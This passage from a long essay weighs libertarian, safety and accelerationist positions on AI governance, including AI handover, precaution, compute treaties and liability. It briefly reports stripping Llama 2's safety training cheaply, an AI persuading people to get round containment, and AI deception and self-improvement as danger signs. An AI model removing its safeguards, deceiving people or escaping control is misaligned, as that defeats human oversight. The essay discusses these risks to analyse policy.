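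Max More expected the Earth to remain "statist" and hoped to build Nozick's framework in space. In 1991 Tom W. Bell proposed somewhere closer, a settlement in international waters called Extropia. It would be "a society based on real consent" and would later join a loose alliance of similar communities, with free trade and offshore banking. Wayne Gramlich called the idea "sea-steading" in 1999, and in 2008 he and Patri Friedman founded the Seasteading Institute with money from Peter Thiel.

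States have not accepted it. The institute signed an agreement with French Polynesia in 2017, but the project collapsed after local opposition. In 2019 an American and his Thai partner fled their floating cabin off Phuket when the authorities accused them of threatening Thailand's sovereignty, and the navy towed the cabin away. Nozick had seen that somebody must protect the right to leave, and he gave that job to a central authority.

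Even an unrestricted right to leave doesn't protect people from a danger that reaches everywhere. According to a 2017 article by Maureen Dowd in *Vanity Fair*, Elon Musk told Demis Hassabis of DeepMind that people needed a colony on Mars in case AI turned on humanity. Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them there.

Bostrom reached nearly the opposite political conclusion to More. He argued that preventing extinction overrides the usual rule against violating national sovereignty, and he described a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the highest level that could enforce agreements on everyone. A superintelligent AI could be one. Nobody could leave a singleton's jurisdiction, so its subjects would depend entirely on how well its founders had designed it. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and transhumanist, objected to this as "AI vanguardism".

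### Heirs or servants

Some people who wanted freedom for themselves also wanted it for machines. In *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that we should think of intelligent machines as our descendants. Parents pass on language, knowledge and customs as well as genes, and Moravec thought this cultural inheritance had become the more important part and that machines would carry it further than bodies can. Good parents do not resent children who surpass them, and he thought humans should likewise give the machines every advantage and step aside when humans had nothing left to contribute. He expected people to have a comfortable retirement first, funded by taxes on robot-run companies.

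The comparison with children assumes that the machines will care about what they inherit. Human children mostly do, partly because they are born with the same emotions as their parents. A machine could know all of Shakespeare and not care about his work. Moravec looks closer to right about the inheritance now than he did in 1988, since companies train AI on vast amounts of human writing. But learning what people value is different from valuing it, as Yudkowsky realised in 2002.

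The idea still has supporters. In a June 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the journalist Jasmine Sun described a man at an AI workshop who worried less about what would happen to humans than that "the monkeys" might still be in charge. She thinks such views are uncommon in the AI laboratories but make it harder to agree on policy. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that Musk first took an interest in AI to oppose the Google founder Larry Page, who was content for machines to succeed humans. Musk has since described the spread of superintelligence to the stars as a success for humanity, which he called a "biological bootloader".

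In a 2004 paper, "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", Yudkowsky proposed an alternative to both an heir and an obedient servant. He began with an example in which a diamond is in one of two boxes, and Fred, who wants the diamond, asks for box A. If you know the diamond is in box B, you serve Fred better by telling him so, or by giving him box B, than by doing what he asked.

Coherent extrapolated volition applies this to everyone. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act where these wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted, and it would need less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. Yudkowsky wanted to stop programmers from imposing their values on the future, and to give rival groups less reason to fight over who writes the AI's goals. He also considered letting one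 person see the result in advance and veto it, but not change it.

Such a machine would be independent of its makers' orders, much as Moravec's would be, but still bound to human wishes. The difficulty is that nobody has had these wishes yet. In 1958 the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers who claim to serve people's "real" selves can use that claim to ignore what people actually say. Yudkowsky can reply that if people would, on reflection, rather make their own mistakes, the AI ought to let them. That answers Berlin only if the AI extrapolates correctly, and people could not easily check this, because they would have to know what they would think if they knew much more. Yudkowsky soon considered the paper out of date, and he has since advised against making anything so ambitious the goal of the first powerful AI.

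### Three hard cases

The differences are clearer in particular cases. The table gives the likely answer of a typical member of each camp, though members of all three camps disagree among themselves.

| | Libertarian | Safety advocate | Accelerationist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person hands their decisions to an AI | Allow it, since the life is theirs | Allow it if they can take the decisions back | Welcome it |
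| A private company builds an AI that will affect everyone | Allow it if the company pays for any harm | Stop it until the company can show it is safe | Allow it, and encourage rivals |
| Somebody publishes a powerful model for anyone to use | Allow it as a form of speech | Forbid it if the model could help to kill many people | Welcome it |

**Handing over one's decisions.** In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) mentions a friend who asked Anthropic's Claude to improve a computer-assisted speed run of *Pokémon Blue*. The friend had never done a speed run of the game, but after a couple of days of prompts he held the world record. A libertarian has no grounds to object. Zhou still felt that something had gone wrong, understandably, because the friend got the record without learning the skill it measures.

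Libertarians disagree about whether people can permanently give up control of their lives. Nozick thought a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. The economist Murray Rothbard thought this was impossible because people cannot transfer their will. They would presumably likewise disagree about a contract that gave an AI permanent control of someone's life.

Safety advocates are more concerned about what happens when everyone delegates their choices to an AI. Suppose people choose well 90% of the time and an AI 95% of the time. Each of a million people would halve their mistakes by delegating. But if they all use the same model and it makes the same mistakes for everyone, all million will be wrong on 5% of questions. If they had chosen for themselves, about 100,000 would have been wrong on each question, and the other 900,000 could have corrected them. Some safety advocates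 would still accept this risk from an AI they knew to be benevolent. Accelerationists disagree, as Andreessen and Land do, about whether machines will end up serving people or the other way round.

Property rights do not settle whether a company may build something that affects everyone, because a company that owns its computers does not own the people it endangers. Nozick saw that if we forbid every risk to others, nobody may drive, but if we let anyone who can pay compensation impose any risk, people will live in fear.

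The compensation a company would owe for risking human extinction depends heavily on the probability. At $10 million a life, a company that created a 1% risk would owe $800 trillion, about seven times what the world produces in a year. For a one-in-a-million risk, it would owe $80 billion, which some technology companies could pay. Two libertarians with identical principles could therefore disagree about whether to let the company go ahead because they estimate the risk differently.

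Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, objects that AI companies are deploying very dangerous technology without the public's consent. Safety advocates mostly agree, but some work for these companies because they think a careful developer should build superintelligence before a careless one does. Critics of the safety movement think its proposals are the greater danger to liberty. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers*, calls the movement's politics authoritarian and cites proposals for mass surveillance of researchers.

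Some opponents of early restrictions take superintelligence seriously. Ball told Robert Wiblin that it will very probably arrive within 20 years, but that a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive". Reactive government works for harms that leave time to react. Accelerationists are also divided, since those who distrust central control have reason to worry about one company pulling far ahead, even if it does so through the market.

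The open release of a powerful AI model has a cypherpunk precedent. In 1995 Zimmermann published PGP's source code as a printed book, because the export rules covered software but not books. But a company that releases a model openly cannot recall it, and the model's safeguards may not last. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

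In *Who Owns the Machines?*, Duncan (2026) fears both cheap AI-powered hacking of badly built infrastructure and a handful of companies using fear to keep the technology from everyone else. Both fears are reasonable, but releasing models openly addresses only the second. A libertarian who supports open release because it seems like publishing a book may think differently if it is more like leaving a loaded gun in the street. Some accelerationists have a commercial reason not to favour open release, because they sell access to closed models, while safety advocates who fear a dictatorship more than terrorism have some reason to favour it.

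### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, tried to answer both fears in his November 2023 essay "My Techno-Optimism", published a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delay costs lives. But he thought AI was different, because it might become a new kind of mind that displaces us. He also distrusted the usual remedy of concentrating advanced AI in one international project, which he thought would lead to a minimal world government run by AI.

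Buterin proposed "d/acc", in which the d stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and "differential". The last refers to Bostrom's older advice to develop protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Buterin argues that people need a strong ruler to protect them where attack is easy, but can do without one if they can protect themselves. He therefore wants faster work on technologies such as vaccines, air filters, secure software and zero-knowledge proofs. These proofs, which continue the cypherpunks' programme fairly directly, let a person show that a statement is true, for example that she is over 18, without revealing anything else.

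Computer security shows how much depends on timing. Weiss-Blatt recounts that in October 2026 experts used AI to find two critical flaws in PHP, the code behind about two-thirds of the web, and several European governments shut down websites while making repairs. Suppose a repair takes a week and attackers need a month to exploit a flaw after hearing of it. Then users are safe. If AI reduces the month to a day, users are exposed for six days, even though the same AI helped the defenders find the flaw.

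Decentralisation carries its own risk. If 1,000 organisations each control an AI that could cause a catastrophe, and each has a 0.1% chance of misusing it in a given year, the chance that at least one misuses it that year is about 63%. With five organisations, the chance is 0.5%. Buterin would answer that good defences make each misuse less harmful, and that five organisations with such power might dominate everyone else.

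Boaz Barak of OpenAI has suggested something similar for AI itself, in which well-behaved AIs would stay far enough ahead to restrain dangerous ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, likes Barak's post but points out that the plan needs a limit on the speed of progress, and that Barak does not know how to set one. Mowshowitz thinks every alternative he has seen to letting AI take charge, except not building superintelligence, is worse or too unstable to last. If he is right, d/acc may delay the problem without solving it.

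Accelerationists can raise a more Hayekian objection, that whoever decides which technologies count as defensive needs the kind of knowledge that planners lack. A better drone, for example, may protect a town or attack it. Buterin can avoid much of this difficulty by funding the technologies he favours and leaving the rest alone, but then other people remain free to accelerate dangerous ones.

In January 2025 he went further. He preferred to make people legally liable for harm from AI, but if that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. If that power doubles every year, a 90% cut would return it to its level a little over three years earlier, and a 99% cut to its level nearly seven years earlier. The chips would need regular approval from international bodies, which could approve all of them or none, so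 nobody could use the system to favour a friend. That rule is an ingenious safeguard against abuse, but the system would still create an extraordinary power, which is surprising from an advocate of decentralisation.

### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November 2026 the heads of AI companies began to quarrel publicly over who should be in charge. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They draw an analogy to self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show the machine is safer, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths.

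Rival executives had already begun to object. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February Amodei had said of life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he had also said that in many others people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

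Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared the question to old arguments that an autocrat's efficiency does not justify taking away people's self-determination. He opposed letting AI govern but had mixed views on letting it finish particular tasks, such as designing a cancer drug.

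"Free will" was a misleading phrase for this, because a king's subjects still have free will but lack a say in how he governs. The executives hardly differ on that point. Castro notes that Altman's position resembles Amodei's, and they all sell machines that are increasingly autonomous in the weak sense. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes Amodei's complaint that rivals repeat slogans "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft sided with Amodei against the slogans. Everyone involved had a commercial interest, and Anthropic had gone public the week before.

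The sincerity of Amodei's denial is harder to judge. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and cites more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public. He traces the most embarrassing evidence, a slide promising a "utopia ruled by god in a box", to a 2023 presentation, and doubts that the company fully approved it. The remarks in Mills's first article mostly concern particular tasks, so they fit the denial better than Williams allows.

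The people who do defend a handover are mostly writers and researchers. Scott Alexander, a rationalist blogger, described five versions in an essay that autumn. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists them as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. "Night watchman" is the libertarian term for the minimal state that Nozick defended, so one version of rule by AI is for people who want as little government as possible. Teslo reads Alexander as preferring "God", in which people let an AI arrange the world as it sees fit once they are convinced it is fully aligned.

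Teslo asks what part the consent of most of humanity would play in this. If 60% of people voted for a permanent handover, the other 40% would lose their say for good, and so would everyone born later. A defender might reply that many aristocrats still lived well after losing power in the industrial revolution, but they were still protected by laws made by other human beings. Where they lost that protection, as in Russia after 1917, they did much worse. According to Williams, Teslo estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. She had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay, so the figure is an impression and not a survey result.

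Many who expect a handover do not want one. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that he would prefer a different outcome, but could see no other once superintelligence exists. Ball calls this view the "silent consensus" and rejects it. He published his lecture in November as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026). He wants people to use AI to expand their own abilities, and looks forward to "not a transhuman, but a man expanded". In 1991, More might have said much the same, but without rejecting the transhuman.

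Amodei's distinction between governing and finishing a task is hardest to maintain inside his own company. He thinks there may need to be limits on how independently AI builds the next AI, but The Straits Times reports that Claude was already writing over 90% of Anthropic's code in September. If a person needs ten minutes to check each code change, 21 people working eight hours each can check 1,000 changes a day. Checking 100,000 changes a day would take about 2,100 people, or another AI.

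## Regulation: precaution, permission and the exception for AI

Amodei can limit how independently AI builds AI at his own company. Whether a government should impose such limits on every company depends partly on how to treat a danger that nobody has yet demonstrated. Regulators faced the same problem with chemicals and pollution long before AI, and many of them chose precaution, an approach the Extropians strongly disliked.

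### Precaution, proaction and permission

The precautionary principle amounts to "better safe than sorry". Its supporters point to asbestos, where governments waited for proof of harm that came too late. *Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes many versions, of which two matter most here. Governments adopted the weak version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. About 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists wrote the strong version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. It applies to any threat to health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with an activity.

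Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, called the weak version of the precautionary principle unobjectionable but argued that the strong version forbids every option, including doing nothing. In his example, a stricter American limit on arsenic in drinking water would cost over $200 million a year and might save more than 100 lives or as few as six. But the expense can also cause deaths, because it makes people poorer and poorer people tend to be less healthy. If every $7 million spent leads to one death, which is one low estimate, the limit would kill about 29 people a year. If it takes $50 million, the limit would kill four. The strong version therefore forbids both adopting the limit and rejecting it, since either could cause deaths.

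Defenders of precaution reply that hardly anybody wants to apply it to every risk, however small. The encyclopedia cites the philosopher Daniel Steel, who found that most supposed cases of excessive precaution involved mild measures, such as a warning label on saccharin in the United States. His finding is less reassuring about AI, where some proposals go far beyond labels.

Max More wrote *The Proactionary Principle* as an alternative to the precautionary principle after a 2004 Extropy Institute summit. It starts from people's freedom to innovate and lists seven factors to consider before restricting that freedom. Under the principle, anyone who proposes a restriction must justify it and count the benefits it would prevent. Known threats take precedence over hypothetical ones, and people should treat natural and technological risks alike. They should consider a restriction only if the possible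 harm has "significant probability and severity", and should keep the restriction proportionate to that harm.

This extends the old Extropian argument about slow drug approval to all technology. More says that every version of the precautionary principle is biased against progress, but most of his criticisms apply only to the strong version. The Rio version already lets a government count the benefits it would lose, because a measure that does more harm than good is not cost-effective. More posted a revised text of his own principle to the Extropians' list in November 2005, and the economics blog at Econlib (2007) later recommended the principle to its readers.

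Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, took a similar position in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that people should be free to try new technologies unless somebody makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, and that society can deal with other problems as they appear. His main example is the Internet, which was closed to commerce until 1989 and flourished once companies could use it without permission. The book opens with a quotation from Hayek and credits the engineer Vint Cerf with tracing the Internet's economic benefits to permissionless innovation. The similarity between Thierer's position and More's principle could easily come from shared reading.

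None of these principles is precise. *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything?* (2017), a post on a technology-policy blog that favours Thierer's approach, concedes that neither side has a widely shared definition of technological harm.

### One model under each principle

Suppose a company wants to release a new AI model that might cause a catastrophe killing 100 million people. Experts put the chance between one in a million and one in 100. A year of testing would certainly find the fault, if there is one, and let the company fix it. But the model would also speed up medical research, so a year's delay would lead to 10,000 more deaths.

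The company should go ahead if the risk is one in a million, since release would then cause 100 expected deaths, but should wait if it is one in 100, which would mean a million. The two choices are equally good at one in 10,000. A simple average of the extreme estimates is about one in 200, which strongly favours the test. Their midpoint in powers of ten is exactly one in 10,000, which favours neither choice.

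| Principle | Who has to produce the evidence | Likely decision while the experts disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Weak precaution | Nobody in particular | The government may require the test if it thinks the test is worth the delay |
| Strong precaution | The company | No release before the test, and perhaps none afterwards |
| Proactionary principle | Whoever wants the test | Release, unless they can show that the chance is significant |
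| Permissionless innovation | Whoever wants the test | Release, and deal with problems later |

Most of these people would agree on what to do if they all knew the probability of catastrophe. They disagree mainly about which side should bear the burden of proof when the evidence is missing. More's factors conflict here, because dealing with known threats first favours release, while choosing the measure with the highest expected value favours the test if the chance of catastrophe is above one in 10,000.

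The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has proposed that people should focus only on avoiding the worst outcome when they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, risk an unacceptable outcome by choosing the other option, and face a realistic threat. AI arguably meets the conditions about probability and an unacceptable outcome, but people disagree about whether the threat is realistic. More would deny that he cares little about further gains, because he thinks the safe option guarantees death from old age.

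The example is hardest for permissionless innovation, because some catastrophes leave no chance to deal with the problem afterward. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, replies that broad restrictions could themselves create existential risks by depriving people of protective technologies. He accepts that some uses of AI may need precaution, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition. He is readier to make an exception for a government that abuses AI than for a machine that escapes control. He has far more evidence for the first danger, because governments have abused their powers many times.

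### Nanotechnologists write their own rules

In February 1999, at least a dozen people met in Monterey, California, to write safety rules for molecular machines that did not yet exist. They included Drexler, Christine Peterson, James Bennett and Mark Miller, all from the circle around the Extropians and the Foresight Institute. According to the institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), the first public version of the rules came out that June.

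The most important rule was that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural environment. Designers could make it depend on an artificial "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside. They should also encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error would scramble all of it and the machines couldn't evolve. Developers who caused harm would be liable, and those who followed the rules might get cheaper insurance. The Foresight Institute credits an insurance requirement to Bill Joy, who joined a discussion of the draft in May 2000, a month after his essay in *Wired*.

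The participants did not endorse any treaty. They argued that a 99.99% effective ban would leave the technology in the hands of the 0.01% who evaded it. But they did not oppose the state on principle, and they expected the rules eventually to become specific enough to enforce by law, with random inspections and stiff penalties. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) went further and recommended controls by governments as well as by researchers and industry.

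Their precedent was the rules that the US National Institutes of Health issued for genetic engineering in the 1970s. Private laboratories voluntarily submitted their experiments for review. This is weaker support for self-regulation than it looks, because the government had already set the standard and required laboratories funded by the institutes to follow it.

Nobody has built a replicator, so the Foresight rules are untested. Their approach would be harder to apply to AI. A replicator that needs an artificial vitamin will stop without it, but a very intelligent machine might persuade somebody to supply whatever it lacks.

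### The argument for an exception

Many people who want strict controls on AI dislike most other regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants governments to regulate the most advanced AI, also founded an organisation that campaigns to repeal the Jones Act, a law that reserves shipping between American ports for American-built ships. People like him usually give only part of their reasoning at a time. Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

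1. Imposing a serious risk on other people without their consent wrongs them, even if they turn out to be lucky.
2. Anyone who builds a superintelligence imposes such a risk on everybody.
3. Normally we can let people take risks and make them pay for the damage. But nobody can compensate the dead, and after extinction there would be no one left to sue.
4. Companies could agree among themselves to stop, but the agreement would not bind a company that refused to sign.
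5. Governments may therefore restrict the building of superintelligence, together if necessary.

The claim about imposed risk has good precedent in libertarian thought. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick pointed out that a system that allows any injury as long as the injurer pays compensation in effect forbids injuries that no payment can compensate. He also asked why some people should have to bear the burdens of others' freedom. He thought neighbours may stop a manufacturer from using a very risky process and owe the owner nothing for the lost profits.

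Nozick could not say how much risk is too much. Setting a limit on expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, doesn't solve the problem, because libertarians of his kind think that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. If the limit is a penny and a life is worth $10 million, imposing a one-in-a-billion chance of death is a violation, which would rule out driving to work. *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* similarly objects that strict self-ownership would seem to forbid any fire unless everyone whose skin the smoke touches had approved it.

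Nozick discussed a solution proposed by the legal scholar Charles Fried, in which people might agree to let one another impose ordinary risks of death because each person gains the same freedom in return. This works for driving, since most adults drive or benefit directly from others who do. But only a few companies can build a superintelligence, so the argument works badly there. Everyone else would bear the risk without gaining a similar freedom, although they might well benefit in other ways, such as from a cure for cancer.

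Most of the disagreement is over whether superintelligence endangers everybody, and philosophy won't settle it. Hayek's knowledge problem is a reason to distrust any official who claims to know the probability of that danger. Winter and Bullock recall in *Radical Optionality* that forecasters kept expecting the growth of solar power to slow or stop, but the industry grew by about 25% a year for over a decade, a rate that makes an industry more than nine times as large in ten years.

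But market prices can't reveal the probability either, for the same reason that Hanson's idea futures could not price extinction. The knowledge problem is a good argument against detailed rules for how to design an AI, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to permit one, because the builders lack the necessary knowledge too.

The point about liability is true of extinction itself, but companies might cause smaller accidents first, and courts can punish those. Hanson based a proposal on this, which I will discuss later.

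A private agreement doesn't bind a company that refuses to sign, but a national law doesn't bind foreign companies either. If this argument against private agreements works, it supports a treaty that covers every country able to build a superintelligence, with some way of dealing with countries that stay out. That might be more regulation than libertarians would like. One private arrangement might also work, in which the very few firms that make the most advanced chips refuse to sell to careless developers. But they would give up a great deal of money, and competition authorities would probably treat the agreement as a cartel.

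Someone who accepts all of this may still reject the state. Nozick tried to show that a minimal state could arise from private protection agencies without violating anyone's rights, partly by appealing to the agencies' right to stop risky behaviour. Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* that this attempt fails at every step. An anarcho-capitalist who agreed with Warren could regard building superintelligence as a crime and still deny that a government may punish it.

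Classical liberals can justify precaution more easily. Their harm principle allows governments to restrict liberty only to prevent harm to others. The encyclopedia describes philosophers who extend it to harms of unknown probability if these are plausible, severe and impossible to compensate. This is very nearly the exception for AI, though the philosophers developed it for other technologies and independently of the Extropians.

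### Singletons, black balls and treaties

Bostrom (2005) saw early that the argument about agreements leads to a single world decision-maker. *What is a Singleton?* describes it as able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows because everyone else enforces it. Apart from keeping the peace, a machine might do so little that most people wouldn't notice it.

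A singleton could prevent arms races and stop a small group from using a new technology to dominate everyone else, but it might also govern badly. When an ordinary country is badly governed, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it, and its rulers may eventually copy a more successful country. None of this can happen if there is only one government, and better surveillance might make that government permanent. Bostrom nevertheless thought it more likely than not that humanity would eventually form a singleton. He added that cryptography could make some kinds harder to create, as the cypherpunks hoped.

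In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asked readers to imagine that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home by sending electricity through metal between sheets of glass. If one person in a million would use such a bomb, 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion would do so, and police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight.

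The Foresight participants had used almost the same observation as an argument against bans. Bostrom concluded that only near-perfect policing would be enough, and described a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticises his hypothesis as a "wet blanket" over belief in liberty and progress. One reader replied that Bostrom gives a reason for surveillance rather than a final verdict on it, and that he discusses its dangers, and the critic partly conceded the point. The reader is right about the text, but a government that wanted such a system would probably quote the reason and leave out the dangers.

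The most powerful AI is easier to police than homemade bombs because training it takes huge buildings full of scarce chips. In his 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky proposed that governments shut down all large computer clusters, cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and track every advanced chip sold. The cap would fall as training methods improved, and militaries would not be exempt. Countries in the agreement would have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

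Yudkowsky wrote that governments should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Thierer misreads the article when he writes that this might mean using nuclear weapons. Accepting that risk is alarming, but existing treaties also rest on threats that could start a war. NATO's members, for example, accept some risk of nuclear war to deter an attack, and few people take that as a proposal for nuclear war.

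The falling ceiling on chips is a bigger problem for a libertarian. Suppose that training a dangerous AI now takes 100,000 chips and that better methods halve this number every year. It would take about 100 chips in ten years and fewer than eight in 14. Inspectors who could once have watched a few hundred buildings would have to watch offices and homes. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggested that nobody should own more than eight of the best 2024 chips without international monitoring. They also wanted to ban research into more efficient training, because it would make the limits fail. The ban would slow the drift towards a surveillance state, but it would do so by restricting what scientists may study and publish. A similar rule for encryption would have made Zimmermann's printed copies of PGP illegal.

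Yudkowsky would presumably accept all this as better than dying. That position follows fairly directly from his estimate of the danger, and a libertarian who shared the estimate would find it hard to object. Someone who puts the risk at 5% has to compare it with the risk that a treaty leads to permanent tyranny, which is no easier to estimate.

### Hanson, Andreessen and Thiel against

Hanson offered a remedy that doesn't require a regulator to know much. "Foom Liability", his 2023 blog post, lists eight signs of a dangerous AI, such as self-improvement, deception and theft. A company whose AI caused an accident would pay damages of (M + H) × Fᴺ, where H is the harm, M is a fixed minimum, F is a number larger than one, and N is the number of signs that contributed. If M is zero and F is 4, an accident that did $1 million of harm and involved five signs would cost the company about $1 billion.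 Companies would have to insure against these damages, so insurers would inspect them and charge the careless ones more.

The proposal deals well with regulatory capture and largely avoids tyranny, because insurers who misjudge the danger lose money and no official decides who may build what. It depends on small disasters coming before large ones. Hanson expects this for the same reasons that led him in 2008 to expect gradual progress, while Yudkowsky expects that an AI clever enough to kill us would avoid giving much warning. Hanson also thinks much fear of AI is really fear of change, since our descendants would have had values we dislike even without AI, just as our ancestors could have objected to ours.

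Andreessen is more suspicious of the people who want regulation. In "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023), he borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's idea of "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported the prohibition of alcohol because they believed drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited because it removed their legal competitors. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers run large AI companies and want licences to keep out start-ups. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. He wants big companies to be free to build AI as fast as they can, but without government protection.

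This is a strong argument against licensing. It is weaker against a ban on building anything more powerful, because a ban would stop the large companies from selling the product they are racing to build. Even so, companies that already had the best models could go on selling them, and no newcomer could legally catch up. Andreessen invests in newcomers, so he also has money at stake.

Peter Thiel put his version of the argument in religious terms in four private lectures on the Antichrist, delivered in San Francisco in September and October 2025. *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* later reported on recordings of them. Thiel doesn't dismiss the dangers of nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI, but he fears that people frightened of Armageddon will accept a world government that promises them "peace and safety", a phrase from St Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. He said that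 in earlier centuries the Antichrist might have been an evil scientist, but that today's would be a "luddite who wants to stop all science", and he named Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples.

Without the theology, Thiel's argument is close to Bostrom's own warning about a bad singleton. Thiel had attacked "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" in a speech at the Oxford Union in 2023, but both men think that fear of catastrophe could produce a world state that nobody could escape. They disagree about whether the catastrophe or the world state is the greater danger. Thiel argues persuasively that a frightened public may give a government too much power. He gives less reason to think that the public will do so over AI in particular, or that a treaty limited to large data centres would grow into a government that controls everything. Treaties on chemical weapons and the ozone layer have not done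 so, though they didn't have to cover a technology that keeps getting cheaper, as a treaty on AI would.

### Washington, 2025 and 2026

By the time Thiel spoke, several of his allies worked in the government. The venture capitalist David Sacks became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen's firm, advised the White House on AI policy. Their side wanted Congress to stop the states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a measure from a budget bill, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

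Both camps then spent heavily on elections. Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the founding donors to Leading the Future, a campaign group that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), from the news site Transformer, reports that the industry's groups did poorly in that month's midterms and the pro-safety groups did well, though AI seems to have decided few races outside some local contests. Democrats won both houses, which Transformer expects to make strong legislation much more likely, but any bill would still need Trump's signature.

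The boldest bill owes little to libertarians of any kind. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a November 2026 article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Legislators face the knowledge problem when they list those traits. If the list is too broad, it bans useful products, which is Reason's complaint, and if it is too narrow, developers can work around it. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

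In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. A company's choice to slow down is compatible with libertarian principles. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If that is right, about 94% of the delay is lost because the rest of the industry carries on. The estimate comes from a forecasting model, not an experiment, but it is consistent with the argument about private agreements.

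Safety advocates can still honestly use libertarian language to defend some controls. A classical liberal who thinks AI might kill everyone can support a treaty on data centres for the same reasons they would support a law against storing explosives in a block of flats. Libertarian language fits badly once the controls extend to published research or chips that people keep at home, and supporters of those controls would do better to admit that they have put survival ahead of liberty.

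Accelerationists have almost the reverse difficulty. They say that nobody should direct the market, but they have asked the federal government to overrule the states. Tom W. Bell wanted legal codes to compete, and fifty states with different AI laws come closer to that than a single federal policy does. Accelerationists can fairly reply that a company can't easily build a separate model for California, so one strict state would in effect regulate the whole country. A classical liberal can support a common market on those grounds. But Thierer also advises the government to make sure the United States has the same AI capabilities as its adversaries. That is harder to reconcile with a dislike of planners, because officials will have to decide which capabilities those are and pay for them.

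Thiel's case is the most awkward, because he co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, police forces and intelligence agencies. In June 2025 he told Ross Douthat that he feared a world state with total control, and Douthat asked whether the Antichrist might find such tools useful. Thiel answered that he obviously didn't think he was doing that.

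## What surveys, fieldwork and funding show

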